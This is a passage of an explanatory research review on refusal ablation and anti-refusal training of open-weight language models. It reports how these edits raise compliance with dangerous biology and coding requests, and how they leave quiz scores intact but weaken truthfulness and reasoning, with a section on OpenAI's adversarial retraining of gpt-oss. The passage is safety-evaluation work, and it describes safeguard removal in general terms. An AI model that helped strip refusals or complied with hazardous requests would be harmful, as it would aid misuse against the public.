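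Even a perfect score on such a test would not show whether a person could carry out the advice. Marshall and colleagues therefore distinguish between tests of a model's knowledge, research performance and refusals, and studies of whether people perform better with its help. Reflection AI's Beam scored 48.5% on a molecular biology test for which 33% is enough to beat the median expert, but the company states that such scores do not establish whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve a user's experiments.

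## Do biology scores change when refusals are removed?

In the most direct test so far, removing a model's refusals hardly changed its score on WMDP-Bio. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI tested 11 open-weight models before and after removal: six of Meta's Llama-3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion.

The researchers altered each model in up to four ways, producing 42 versions in total. One way was refusal ablation, and the other three were short rounds of further training. One round used 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, on subjects from market manipulation to weapons, to simulate someone removing safeguards on purpose. The other two used 50 and 1,000 harmless answers to simulate someone adapting a model for an ordinary job and weakening its refusals by accident.

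### Accuracy and compliance before and after

The table shows the nine models that the researchers managed to ablate. Its last two columns use the researchers' formula, which multiplies accuracy on WMDP-Bio by compliance with dangerous biology requests.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 57% | 56% | 2% | 67% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
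| Llama-3.2 3B | 66% | 66% | 3% | 85% | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 73% | 74% | 0% | 98% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 83% | 82% | 39% | 100% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 82% | 82% | 18% | 99% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% | 65% | 75% | 92% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 74% | 43% | 99% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81% | 81% | 20% | 100% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 84% | 21% | 98% | 0.82 | 0.65 |

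Accuracy fell slightly in four models, rose slightly in one and stayed the same in four. The largest change was a drop of two percentage points, or about 25 questions out of 1,273. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, puts the margin of error on a single WMDP-Bio score at about two points either way. A model whose score stayed the same could still have gained a few correct answers and lost as many others. The study reports only totals, which don't show whether this happened.

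Dombrowski and colleagues summarise their results by saying that compliance with dangerous requests rose from under 5% to as much as 95%, but their detailed results vary more than that. As released, only the Llama models in sizes other than 70 billion parameters complied with under 5% of dangerous requests, while the Qwen models complied with 20% to 75%. After ablation, every model with at least 7 billion parameters complied with 98% or more.

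Further training left accuracy almost as stable. Apart from the smallest Qwen model, no trained version gained more than one point or lost more than four. The smallest Qwen went from 51% to 45% after training on the harmful examples, and to 54% or 55% after training on the harmless ones. That four-point rise is the biggest gain in the study, but it is weak evidence of new biological knowledge, because the training data were general conversations and the released model scored only five points above what O'Brien and colleagues got by always choosing the longest answer. Practice at producing answers could easily explain a change of this size.

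Training Llama-3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless examples, many of which were refusals, raised its compliance from 0% to 86%, compared with 73% after training on harmful examples. Its accuracy was 73% before training and after either kind of training. A model can evidently come to refuse much less often without being trained on any harmful answers, so a large rise in compliance doesn't show that it has learned anything dangerous.

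### Why the safety gap grows with model size

Larger models have more biological knowledge, but refusals keep users from getting most of it. Most of the released Llama models have a product below 0.05, regardless of size. Removing the refusals makes accuracy the main limit on the product. Accuracy rises from 56% in the smallest ablated Llama to 82% in the largest, or from about 41% to 76% after correcting for guessing.

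Knowledge is only part of the explanation, however. Between the ablated Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose by about a third, while compliance rose by nearly a half. The smaller model may not have refused more often. The AI judge was developed to assess how harmful a reply is, so it may not have counted muddled answers as compliance. The smallest Qwen model complied with 74% of dangerous requests as released but only 51% after training on compliant answers, a drop more easily explained by worse answers than by new refusals. If muddled answers did lower the compliance scores, the formula partly counts ability twice, once in accuracy and again in compliance.

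In the Qwen family, the safety gap grew from 0.10 to 0.65 mostly because the larger models refused more before ablation. The released models' compliance fell from 75% at 1.5 billion parameters to 21% at 72 billion. Training a model only to refuse more reliably would widen its gap in the same way. The gap is a good measure of how misleading it is to test only the released version. The product after removal is more informative about the risk of misuse, and in the Qwen models it rose only from 0.60 to 0.82.

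### Exceptions at both ends of the range

The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models do not follow the trend. As released, Llama-3.3 complied with 18% of dangerous biology requests and Llama-3.1 with 39%, whereas the other Llama models complied with 3% or fewer. The 70-billion-parameter models therefore have smaller safety gaps than the 8-billion-parameter model, although they have more biological knowledge and comply at least as often after ablation. Dombrowski and colleagues say that earlier work also found Llama-3.3-70B unusually compliant, but they do not explain why.

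The study has no ablation result for the 405-billion-parameter Llama because the model was too large for the researchers' eight-GPU machine at full precision, and they could not make a good ablated version from a compressed copy. They did train the compressed copy on the 51 harmful examples. Its compliance rose from 3% to 80% and its accuracy stayed at 85%, for a safety gap of about 0.65, compared with about 0.32 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama after the same training. The general pattern extends to the largest model, but only the training results show this.

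Ablation also failed on the smallest Qwen model, but for a different reason. The researchers found no direction that both clearly distinguished refusals and could be removed without disturbing the model's responses to harmless requests. The model already complied with most dangerous requests, so it may have had little organised refusal to find.

The study required edits to leave harmless responses undisturbed, so it tested edits chosen to do little damage. Hobbyists who publish uncensored models may be less careful, and the accuracy of a typical download could fall further than these figures suggest.

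### Answer quality after ablation and after training

One clear difference between the two methods did not show up in multiple-choice accuracy. Dombrowski and colleagues had the models answer 100 harmless trivia questions in their own words, and another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated the replies. Eight of the nine ablated models scored within two points of their originals, and the ninth, Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost five. Further training typically lowered scores by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in the larger models. Llama-3.1 8B fell from 93% to 70% after training on the harmful examples, although its WMDP-Bio score did not change.

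The loss may come more from how these models answer than from what they know. Several of the published training examples are a brief, agreeable reply followed by questions to the user, and a model that copied this style would do badly on trivia. Whatever the cause, the user gets a worse answer. The product of accuracy and compliance doesn't reflect the loss, so it probably overstates how useful the trained versions are compared with the ablated ones.

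These ratings are also modest evidence that ablation preserves more than the ability to choose multiple-choice answers. The evidence is limited because topics such as a film or a Shakespeare play have little to do with biology, and 100 questions are too few to detect a small loss.

### Why a multiple-choice score has little room to move

The format of WMDP-Bio already prevents most refusals, which helps explain why scores stay stable when refusals are removed. Epifantsev and colleagues studied this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the nine models that FAR.AI ablated, using 154 questions from all three WMDP subjects. The model usually refused these questions when they were open-ended but could answer them correctly when given options. With the options but no instructions about format, it still had about a 50% chance of beginning a refusal. Telling it to reply with only a letter cut this to about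 5% and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 75%.

Inside the model, the tendency to refuse open questions builds up gradually from about the eleventh layer. On multiple-choice questions, the correct letter becomes likely suddenly, between layers 15 and 18, and the tendency to refuse never develops. To test whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal, the researchers disabled the ten components that contributed most to the choice. The probability of the correct letter fell from 77% to about 65%, and the probability of a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random components had little effect. The result was much weaker in Qwen3-8B, the other model they tested.

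WMDP-Bio is therefore a good test of whether ablation has added or destroyed facts a model can recognise, but a poor guide to the written answers a user would get. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, yet the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives the larger gpt-oss model a score of 86.3% on WMDP-Bio, with refusals on only 0.6% of questions. Even if ablation turned all of those refusals into correct answers, the score would rise by less than one percentage point.

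### A parallel from computer code

Written answers are easier to check in programming than in biology. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) used programming tasks to separate models' willingness from their ability. They asked three models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family to rewrite safe Python programs to include SQL injection, a common flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database. Such examples could help train software that detects the flaw.

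The researchers used 70 safe programs: 20 longer web applications and 50 short snippets. Each model tried every program three times before ablation and three times after, for 1,260 attempts across all models. Three automatic checkers tested for the flaw, and two of the researchers then inspected every program that at least one checker flagged. In each table cell, the first figure is for the web applications and the second is for the snippets.

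| Model size | Refused before | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0% / 7% | 32% / 50% | 25% / 48% |
| 7 billion | 73% / 5% | 22% / 94% | 90% / 89% |
| 14 billion | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 88% / 97% |

After ablation, refusals were at or near zero in all three models. The largest model went from complete failure to almost complete success. The smallest had rarely refused before ablation, and it did not improve because it lacked the ability to do the task. When it failed, it often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the code.

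Judging by results before ablation, the 3-billion-parameter model appeared the most dangerous on the web applications and the 14-billion-parameter model appeared harmless. Removing the refusals reversed that order, which is the strongest reason for testing an open-weight model without them.

Before ablation, the 7-billion-parameter model answered in only 16 of its 60 attempts on the web applications, and 13 of those answers contained the flaw, a success rate of 81%. After ablation, it answered in all 60 and succeeded in 90%. Carleo and colleagues conclude that the edit merely stopped the refusals, and that the refused requests then turned out as they would have if the original model had complied. The figures fit that conclusion, but 16 answers are too few to establish it, and the requests a model refuses may be easier or harder than the ones it accepts.

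The study has other limitations. All three models come from one family, and the researchers tested only one kind of flaw in one programming language. They ran compressed copies, and compression may have hurt the smallest model most. They also checked each ablated model for damage before using it and would have redone any edit that failed this check. An attempt counted as a failure if none of the three checkers noticed the flaw, so the success rates may be slightly too low.

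### What carries over to biology

The general pattern should carry over from code to biology. Ablation isn't specific to code, and in both subjects it made models far more compliant without giving weaker models the ability they lacked. The code results also suggest that WMDP-Bio, which rewards guesses, understates the differences between ablated models. Accuracy among FAR.AI's ablated models ranged from 56% to 84%, while success ranged from 25% to 97% when Carleo and colleagues required finished work. A test of written biology answers might show a similarly wide range.

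Neither the percentages nor the model sizes carry over to biology. SQL injection is a textbook flaw, and the models in this family were trained on a great deal of Python. A 7-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as one twice its size, probably because the task was too easy to show what the larger one could do. Someone troubleshooting an experiment may need a far more capable model, and a result about databases can't show how much more capable.

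A willing model also achieves less by answering a biology question correctly than by writing working code. Even a flawed program is a finished product that software can test within seconds, whereas a biology answer is at best advice about physical work that someone still has to do.

### Biology scores for the models of 2026

There is little direct evidence comparing biology scores before and after refusals are removed. FAR.AI's nine ablated models all date from 2024, the largest has 72 billion parameters, and every accuracy figure comes from one multiple-choice test. Tests of the leading open-weight models of 2026 have usually measured knowledge or willingness to answer in the released version, without comparing it with an ablated one.

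The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that users can ablate such a model, so it calls its safeguard results a lower bound. But CAISI did not test a version without the trained refusals. Its biology test measures whether a model complies and how much relevant detail it gives, but not whether that detail is correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models.

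The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on different tasks, and the model refused none of the dual-use biology ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article also reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cybersecurity. If a released model refuses nothing in a test, refusals aren't lowering its score, so any change after ablation would be a side effect. CAISI's results suggest that this would not hold for every biology request, since GLM-5.2 declined some.

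Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, has a WMDP-Bio score with its refusals intact but none after ablation. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, ran the model without its provider's filter and measured an accuracy of 88.9%, even though the model declined 86.5% of unsafe requests in a separate test of general refusal behaviour. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that nobody outside the developer, Moonshot, can say how K3 behaves once its refusals are removed. K3 is also almost 40 times the size of the largest model that FAR.AI ablated, so ablation may not leave its accuracy equally intact.

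The same audit shows how easily someone could mistake fewer refusals for more knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model, scored 26.4% on WMDP-Bio, about the score expected from guessing. Agarwal found that a filter had blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions, and that the model scored 65.1% on the rest. One person did the audit, but the figures are consistent, since 65.1% of the 516 unblocked questions is about 26.4% of the full set.

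WMDP-Bio also leaves little room to measure gains in the newest models, even in a careful before-and-after test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives scores between 78% and 86% for four open-weight models, and K3 scores higher still. A model that already answers 89% of the questions correctly can gain at most 11 points, and some of the remaining questions may be ambiguous or have faulty answer keys. The test could still reveal serious damage from ablation, but researchers would need harder questions to detect added knowledge in models this strong.

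## What else does refusal removal change or damage?

Refusal ablation barely changes most models' scores on biology and general-knowledge quizzes. But it can weaken a model's reasoning, make it state more falsehoods and shift its judgements on subjects it never refused to discuss. These side effects range from negligible to severe, depending on the model.

### Quick answers and long reasoning

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* provides the clearest evidence that general knowledge survives ablation. It tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 academic subjects. Removing the refusal direction changed the scores by −2.1 to +0.7 percentage points, while removing a random direction changed them by −0.6 to +0.5. Only the largest model, Qwen3-32B, lost more than a fraction of a point when the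 refusal direction was removed. Removing a random direction did not lower its score, so the loss may be a real effect of removing refusal, but it was only 21 questions.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found larger losses in four models that reason at length before they answer. They used a mathematics competition for strong school students (AIME 2025), a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and a collection of hard reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Extra Hard). Ten of the 12 scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. A 20% fall on this scale would take a score of 50% down to 40%. Some of the individual falls are small enough to be chance. But if each score were as likely to rise as to fall, ten or more falls out of 12 would happen only about 2% of the time. (That calculation treats the scores as independent, which they are not quite.)

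The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the MMLU test, the researchers cut each reply off after four words or pieces of words and took the first letter they found as the answer, so the models had to rely on immediate recall. The other tests require long chains of reasoning, in which one early mistake can make the final answer wrong.

Refusal removal can damage a model considerably without lowering its MMLU score. The researchers could not find a clean refusal direction in Gemma-3-12B, one of the six models. Their edit removed a good deal of ordinary behaviour along with the refusals, but the model's MMLU score rose by 0.1 points.

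Ablation also made the smaller gpt-oss model fail to finish its reasoning more often. On a set of harmful requests, it failed in 2.4% of attempts before ablation. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried two versions of the refusal direction, and the failure rate rose to 4.1% with one and 39.9% with the other. Some of the unfinished reasoning repeated itself or turned into gibberish. The benchmark losses come from the version with the 4.1% failure rate, so these failures probably explain only a small part of them.

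### How far the results vary

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tried four published ablation methods on 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Only three models have complete scores from before and after the edit, each under three of the methods. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic problems), and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene). The table gives the smallest and largest changes across the three methods, in percentage points.

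| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Everyday scenes (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | −0.5 to 0.0 | −4.5 to −0.2 | −0.2 to +0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.8 to −0.3 | −0.9 to −0.2 | −0.2 to +0.1 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | −1.6 to 0.0 | −18.8 to +1.5 | −1.5 to −0.2 |

Refusal removal harmed arithmetic most, and its effect on arithmetic also varied most. One method lowered Yi's score from 70.9% to 52.1% but lowered Mistral's by less than 0.2 points. Another method raised Yi's score slightly. The standard error of an arithmetic score was about 1.3 points, so Yi's gain could be chance, but its loss is too large for that.

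Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some of the same internal machinery. That alone wouldn't explain why the other two methods didn't hurt Yi's arithmetic as well. Arithmetic may be more sensitive to any disturbance because errors accumulate. Suppose every problem took five steps and a single mistake ruined the answer. If the model's accuracy on each step fell from 93.4% to 87.8%, the share of problems it solved would fall from about 71% to about 52%, which would account for the whole loss.

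Young used one run per edit and each method's default settings, so some of the differences may be due to the settings. The results still show that one model's losses don't reliably predict another's.

Larger losses also do not necessarily mean that more refusals were removed. People who make these edits usually check them with KL divergence, a statistic that compares the probabilities that the original and edited models give to each possible first word of a reply to a harmless request. A value of zero means no change. Young applied one method to eight models and got values from 0.043 to 1.646. The models that changed most also tended to keep the most refusals.

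A low value does not guarantee that a model's abilities are intact either. In a later study of ten models, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) selected only edits with a value of 0.1 or less and found that this did not limit the loss of ability. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the ablated model had a value of only 0.10, yet its scores on general tests fell by an average of 12.3% relative to the original model's, and its score on GPQA Diamond fell by 27.8%.

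### Judgements that have nothing to do with refusal

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether ablation changes a model's decisions in a task that gives it no reason to refuse. Two models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, played the research director of an investment fund. They read analysts' briefs and a debate about a company listed in Warsaw, then predicted whether its share price would rise or fall. The original models never refused this task. The original and ablated versions of each model made five attempts at each prediction, for 60 companies in each of 18 weeks, giving 21,600 decisions in total.

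The ablated Gemma predicted a market rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original Gemma, and the ablated Qwen 7.4 points more often than the original Qwen. These gaps appeared both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell. The original and ablated versions were all about as accurate as a coin toss.

Fafuła also asked the models to argue against their own decisions. Both ablated versions wrote more, but words expressing doubt fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen. The models' stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

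The shift towards optimism is the strongest of these findings, because Fafuła predicted it in a plan registered before the experiment. A second registered prediction, about very low confidence, failed, and Fafuła finalized the list of doubt words only after collecting the data. One producer made both ablated models, and the whole task was in Polish. The study had no random-direction control, so another edit of similar size might have shifted the decisions just as much. The study is good evidence that these ablated models differ from their originals in more than their refusals, but weaker evidence that removing refusal caused the differences.

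Refusal removal also changed how models assessed their own activity in two studies. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, researchers forced models to begin their replies to harmful requests with a compliant opening, then asked whether they had meant to say it. Llama-3.1-8B originally answered yes for 56% of its natural replies and 29% of the forced ones. After ablation, it answered yes for 61% of both, so it no longer distinguished them. Random edits also narrowed the difference, but by less. By contrast, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that ablation made five models better at detecting concepts that researchers had inserted into their activations, while random edits brought little or no improvement.

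Ablation can also make an answer more complete. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that a model toned down or left out sensitive content in 12.3% of its summaries before ablation and 3.7% after. The original model sometimes omitted crucial details of an offence. Ablation made it more likely to include such details, which were already in the documents it was summarising.

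### Popular community models

Most people who use an uncensored model download one made by a stranger. *What does abliteration actually cost* examined one such model, an ablated Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads. It scored 83.8% on MMLU, compared with 84.4% for the original. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body, it scored 5.8 or 6.9 points lower than the original, depending on the scoring method.

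Careless work explains little of the loss, although the producer describes this edit as a crude proof of concept. A more careful procedure from Arditi and colleagues screens many candidate directions and rejects those that disturb harmless replies. When it was applied to the same model, the model still lost about six points, compared with about seven for the popular version on the same scoring. The careful version also refused less often than the popular one.

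Other careful edits also lowered TruthfulQA scores. TruthfulQA was the main exception to the stable scores that Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen lost 1.4 points and a 34-billion-parameter Yi lost 3.5. The model in the criminal-law study lost 7.1 points, while its scores for general knowledge, everyday scenes and following instructions changed by at most one point. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from removing refusal itself, at least in these models. Wollschläger and colleagues reduced the loss by choosing directions more precisely.

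Careless work probably explains some of the worst results. On the website of the hosting company FriendliAI, a hobbyist reports tests of three community edits of a 9-billion-parameter model and three edits of a 27-billion-parameter model. The worst edit of the smaller model lost 12.7 points on TruthfulQA, 5.7 on arithmetic and 1.5 on MMLU. The edits of the larger model lost 3.2% to 8.2% on TruthfulQA, while their arithmetic scores held steady or rose. One person's informal tests are weak evidence, but their results match those of the more formal studies, in which truthfulness falls more consistently than arithmetic.

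A downloaded model can also have faults unrelated to the ablation. Fafuła found that the ablated Gemma came with an outdated formatting file, which garbled the instructions before they reached the model. Fafuła threw out the first results and repeated the work with the correct file. An ordinary user might never notice the fault, and would then get worse performance than the published scores suggest.

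Uncensored models made by anti-refusal training have problems of their own. FAR.AI's trained versions wrote much worse answers than its ablated ones. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), Khursheed, Sosis and Roger examined models trained to help with any request. Most were sycophantic, hard to steer with instructions and inconsistent in character, and some behaved badly in ways unrelated to refusal. Further training on questions about character reduced these problems, so training a model to comply does not inevitably cause them.

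### Knowing the truth and stating a falsehood

A lower TruthfulQA score could mean that a model has lost knowledge, or that it still has the knowledge but gives false answers more often. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, tried to distinguish between these explanations. The experimenter trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using only a model's activations. If ablation had erased the model's knowledge, the classifier should have done worse afterwards.

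An ablated Qwen with 27 billion parameters kept its knowledge but used it less often. Its accuracy hardly changed, going from 87.3% to 86.7%, but when it had to choose between one true and one false answer, it chose the true one 46.3% of the time, down from 49.9%.

The effect was larger when models wrote their own answers to 790 TruthfulQA questions. An answer counted as containing a falsehood only if two AI judges agreed that it did.

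| Model | Answers with a falsehood before | Answers with a falsehood after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 18.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 31.5% | 30.8% |

In one example, the original Qwen answered that the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" has no recorded composer, while the ablated version confidently named one. Such invented details, added to otherwise correct answers, account for much of Qwen's increase in confident errors. Gemma showed no change, so ablation does not always cause them.

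The usual check would not have caught the problem. Qwen's KL divergence was only 0.034, partly because the check uses ordinary requests and not questions that invite a false answer. The statistic is also insensitive to close calls. Suppose a model gives a true answer a probability of 0.55 and a false one 0.45, and ablation swaps the two. The model now prefers the falsehood, but the KL divergence is

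0.55 × ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ 0.02

Young's 2025 comparison treats anything under 0.1 as excellent preservation.

This experiment comes closest to directly measuring confident error after ablation, but it needs repeating. The experimenter edited each model only once, and both judges were AI models from the same family that agreed only moderately with human graders. LessWrong also automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing, so few specialists may have examined it.

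An edited model may also make confident errors by guessing when it should decline to answer. Removing only the safety direction leaves many of a model's other refusals in place. But Joad and colleagues also calculated a direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal they studied, and removing it suppressed every kind, including refusals of requests beyond the model's abilities. An edit meant to stop a model from ever declining could therefore remove useful admissions of ignorance, although nobody has measured how often the popular community models have this fault.

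### What the losses mean for misuse

None of these experiments compared written biology answers before and after ablation. Researchers have measured stable multiple-choice scores in biology, weaker reasoning in several models and more frequent falsehoods in two. It is reasonable to infer from these results that an ablated model will also make more mistakes when it advises someone on laboratory work. Such advice resembles the arithmetic problems more than a quiz, because many steps have to be right and an invented detail in one can ruin the rest.

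The effect on a user would depend on what they already know. An experienced biologist could recognise many of the errors and keep the useful parts of an answer. A novice can judge an answer by little except how confident it sounds, and Fafuła's results suggest that ablation can remove some of the words that signal doubt. A sycophantic model might also agree with a novice's mistaken idea. This too is inference, because no experiment described here tested whether people notice an ablated model's errors, but it assumes only that beginners are poor judges of expert advice.

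Confident errors would tend to waste the time and materials of someone who intends harm, which lowers their chance of success. The errors could also cause an accident or encourage a person who would otherwise have given up. Estimating risk by multiplying a quiz score by a compliance rate misses these effects and probably overstates how much an ablated model helps a novice. Young cites a computer security experiment in which removing one direction raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but raised the score on a security task only from 46% to 50%.

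The losses are too uneven to serve as a safeguard. Some ablated models show almost none, and even the ablated Qwen answered about 69% of questions chosen because people often get them wrong without a detected falsehood. Some researchers have tried to cause such errors on purpose. Young describes a defence that makes most of a model's answers to hazardous requests false once someone has removed its refusals. Its value depends on the user being unable to tell that the answers are false.

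## When does further training add biological ability?

Refusal ablation gives a model no new source of biological facts, but further training can, depending on the kind. Anti-refusal training rewards or demonstrates compliance and is not meant to teach a subject, while domain training is. A producer can combine the two.

### Why compliant chats teach little biology

Training a model on example chats adjusts its weights to make each example reply slightly more likely. A few thousand compliant replies may cover many subjects, but nearly all begin by agreeing to help. The training therefore reinforces compliance thousands of times and may present any particular fact only once. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation, since training on 51 harmful examples ended most of Llama-3.1 8B's refusals without changing its WMDP-Bio score.

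The examples also contain very little text. If 4,000 chats averaged 500 tokens (words or parts of words) each, they would total 2 million tokens. OpenAI pretrained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and even 2 trillion would be a million times as many as in the chats. A model that actually lacks biological knowledge may need far more text than a set of chats supplies. Some of the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without dangerous biology still scored low on it after adversarial training on up to 300 million tokens, 150 times as many as in the 4,000 chats. A few thousand chats could still teach useful facts if specialists wrote all of them about one narrow subject, but training on those chats would be domain training.

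*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 as evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. Those studies are becoming outdated, because most of today's reasoning models came later and get more of their ability from post-training.

Better reasoning may not make up for missing facts, however. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, suggests that much biological knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and cannot simply reason out. The company treats this as an open question, because a capable enough model might work out some of what it never read.

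Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. Instead of learning from example answers, the model writes its own, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader only passes or fails each answer, it supplies at most one bit of information each time. Ten thousand such grades hold no more information than a text file of about 200 words, which is far too little to teach the model a textbook's worth of facts. But they can add ability by teaching the model to reason more carefully, search better or make fuller use of what it has read, so that it reaches correct answers it used to miss.

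### How OpenAI retrained gpt-oss

OpenAI tried both kinds of training on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues set out to measure how dangerous the larger gpt-oss model, which has 117 billion parameters, could become. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused, but Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker could retrain the model.

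OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate the attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal reinforcement learning methods.

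One version received only anti-refusal training, which rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%. With a little tuning, the researchers could do this without lowering the model's scores on general tests such as GPQA.

For another version of the model, Wallace and colleagues combined anti-refusal training with training in biology and practice at searching the web. The training material included public and in-house question sets on biology and chemistry, web research tasks, and laboratory procedures containing deliberate mistakes. They added the faulty procedures because early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes. They point out that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of this material.

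### Results by test

The researchers compared the biology-trained version with human experts, three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. The table combines their results with the expert scores from the model card.

| Test | Task | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
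| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | Above the baseline of about 20% | Lower | Too close to call against all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | Above an 80th-percentile expert (63%), but not above the experts' consensus (80%) | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in published procedures | Below the median expert (42%) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
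| TroubleshootingBench | Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures | Below an 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) | Lower | Clearly above all three |

The researchers trained the model partly on finding mistakes, but it still scored below the experts on both tests of that skill. Its one-point lead over o3 means little, especially because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which covers the release version, o3 is ahead on that test too.

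SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. The retrained gpt-oss averaged close to o3 on these tests and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. SecureBio also set longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. According to OpenAI, the retrained gpt-oss was less reliable and less thorough than o3 in this wider assessment.

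OpenAI classes a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had already judged o3 below that level, and its internal Safety Advisory Group decided that the retrained gpt-oss was too.

### Lost refusals, web access and added skill

Part of the gain came from lost refusals, since the released model had refused the long-form questions and scored zero. The released model rarely refused questions on the other three tests in the table, so any gains there had to come from greater ability or from the web.

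Wallace and colleagues credit most of the biology improvement to anti-refusal training and the browser. Their parallel experiment in cybersecurity supports this, because domain training achieved little there without much help from either. After they trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges, its score on professional-level challenges rose so slightly that the change could be due to chance. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests. The retrained model did not try to use the browser in 74% of attempts, and it found something useful in only 4%. The comparison is imperfect, because many of the hacking failures came from general faults such as poor time management, which matter less when a model is answering a biology question.

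When a model can use a browser, its biology score measures what the model and the web can do together. The text it finds online enters its input for that one conversation but does not change its weights. A user who keeps the model offline for secrecy can't draw on that information and so has a less capable system than the score suggests.

Anyone with a search engine can already access information on the open web, so any uplift from the model comes from finding the right pages, judging them and combining their contents. This may help a novice a great deal but a specialist very little.

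Web access can also make up for knowledge that a model lacks. Casper and colleagues note that a model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers supplied a text containing the answer. A model using the web would have to find that text itself. Human experts search their own fields better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test in large ones.

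The retrained model fell short on both tests of finding mistakes, perhaps partly because its browser could find less relevant material. TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that are not online, and OpenAI blocked websites that could have given away the answers to ProtocolQA. The block makes ProtocolQA stricter than real use, since a private user could look up a published procedure. But unpublished, hands-on knowledge would be unavailable online to that user too.

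The researchers also had many copies of the model answer the same question and took the most common answer. This did not raise scores on tacit knowledge or troubleshooting. If the mistakes had been scattered, voting should have corrected some of them, so the model probably either lacked the knowledge or consistently misunderstood it.

### Did the release add little risk?

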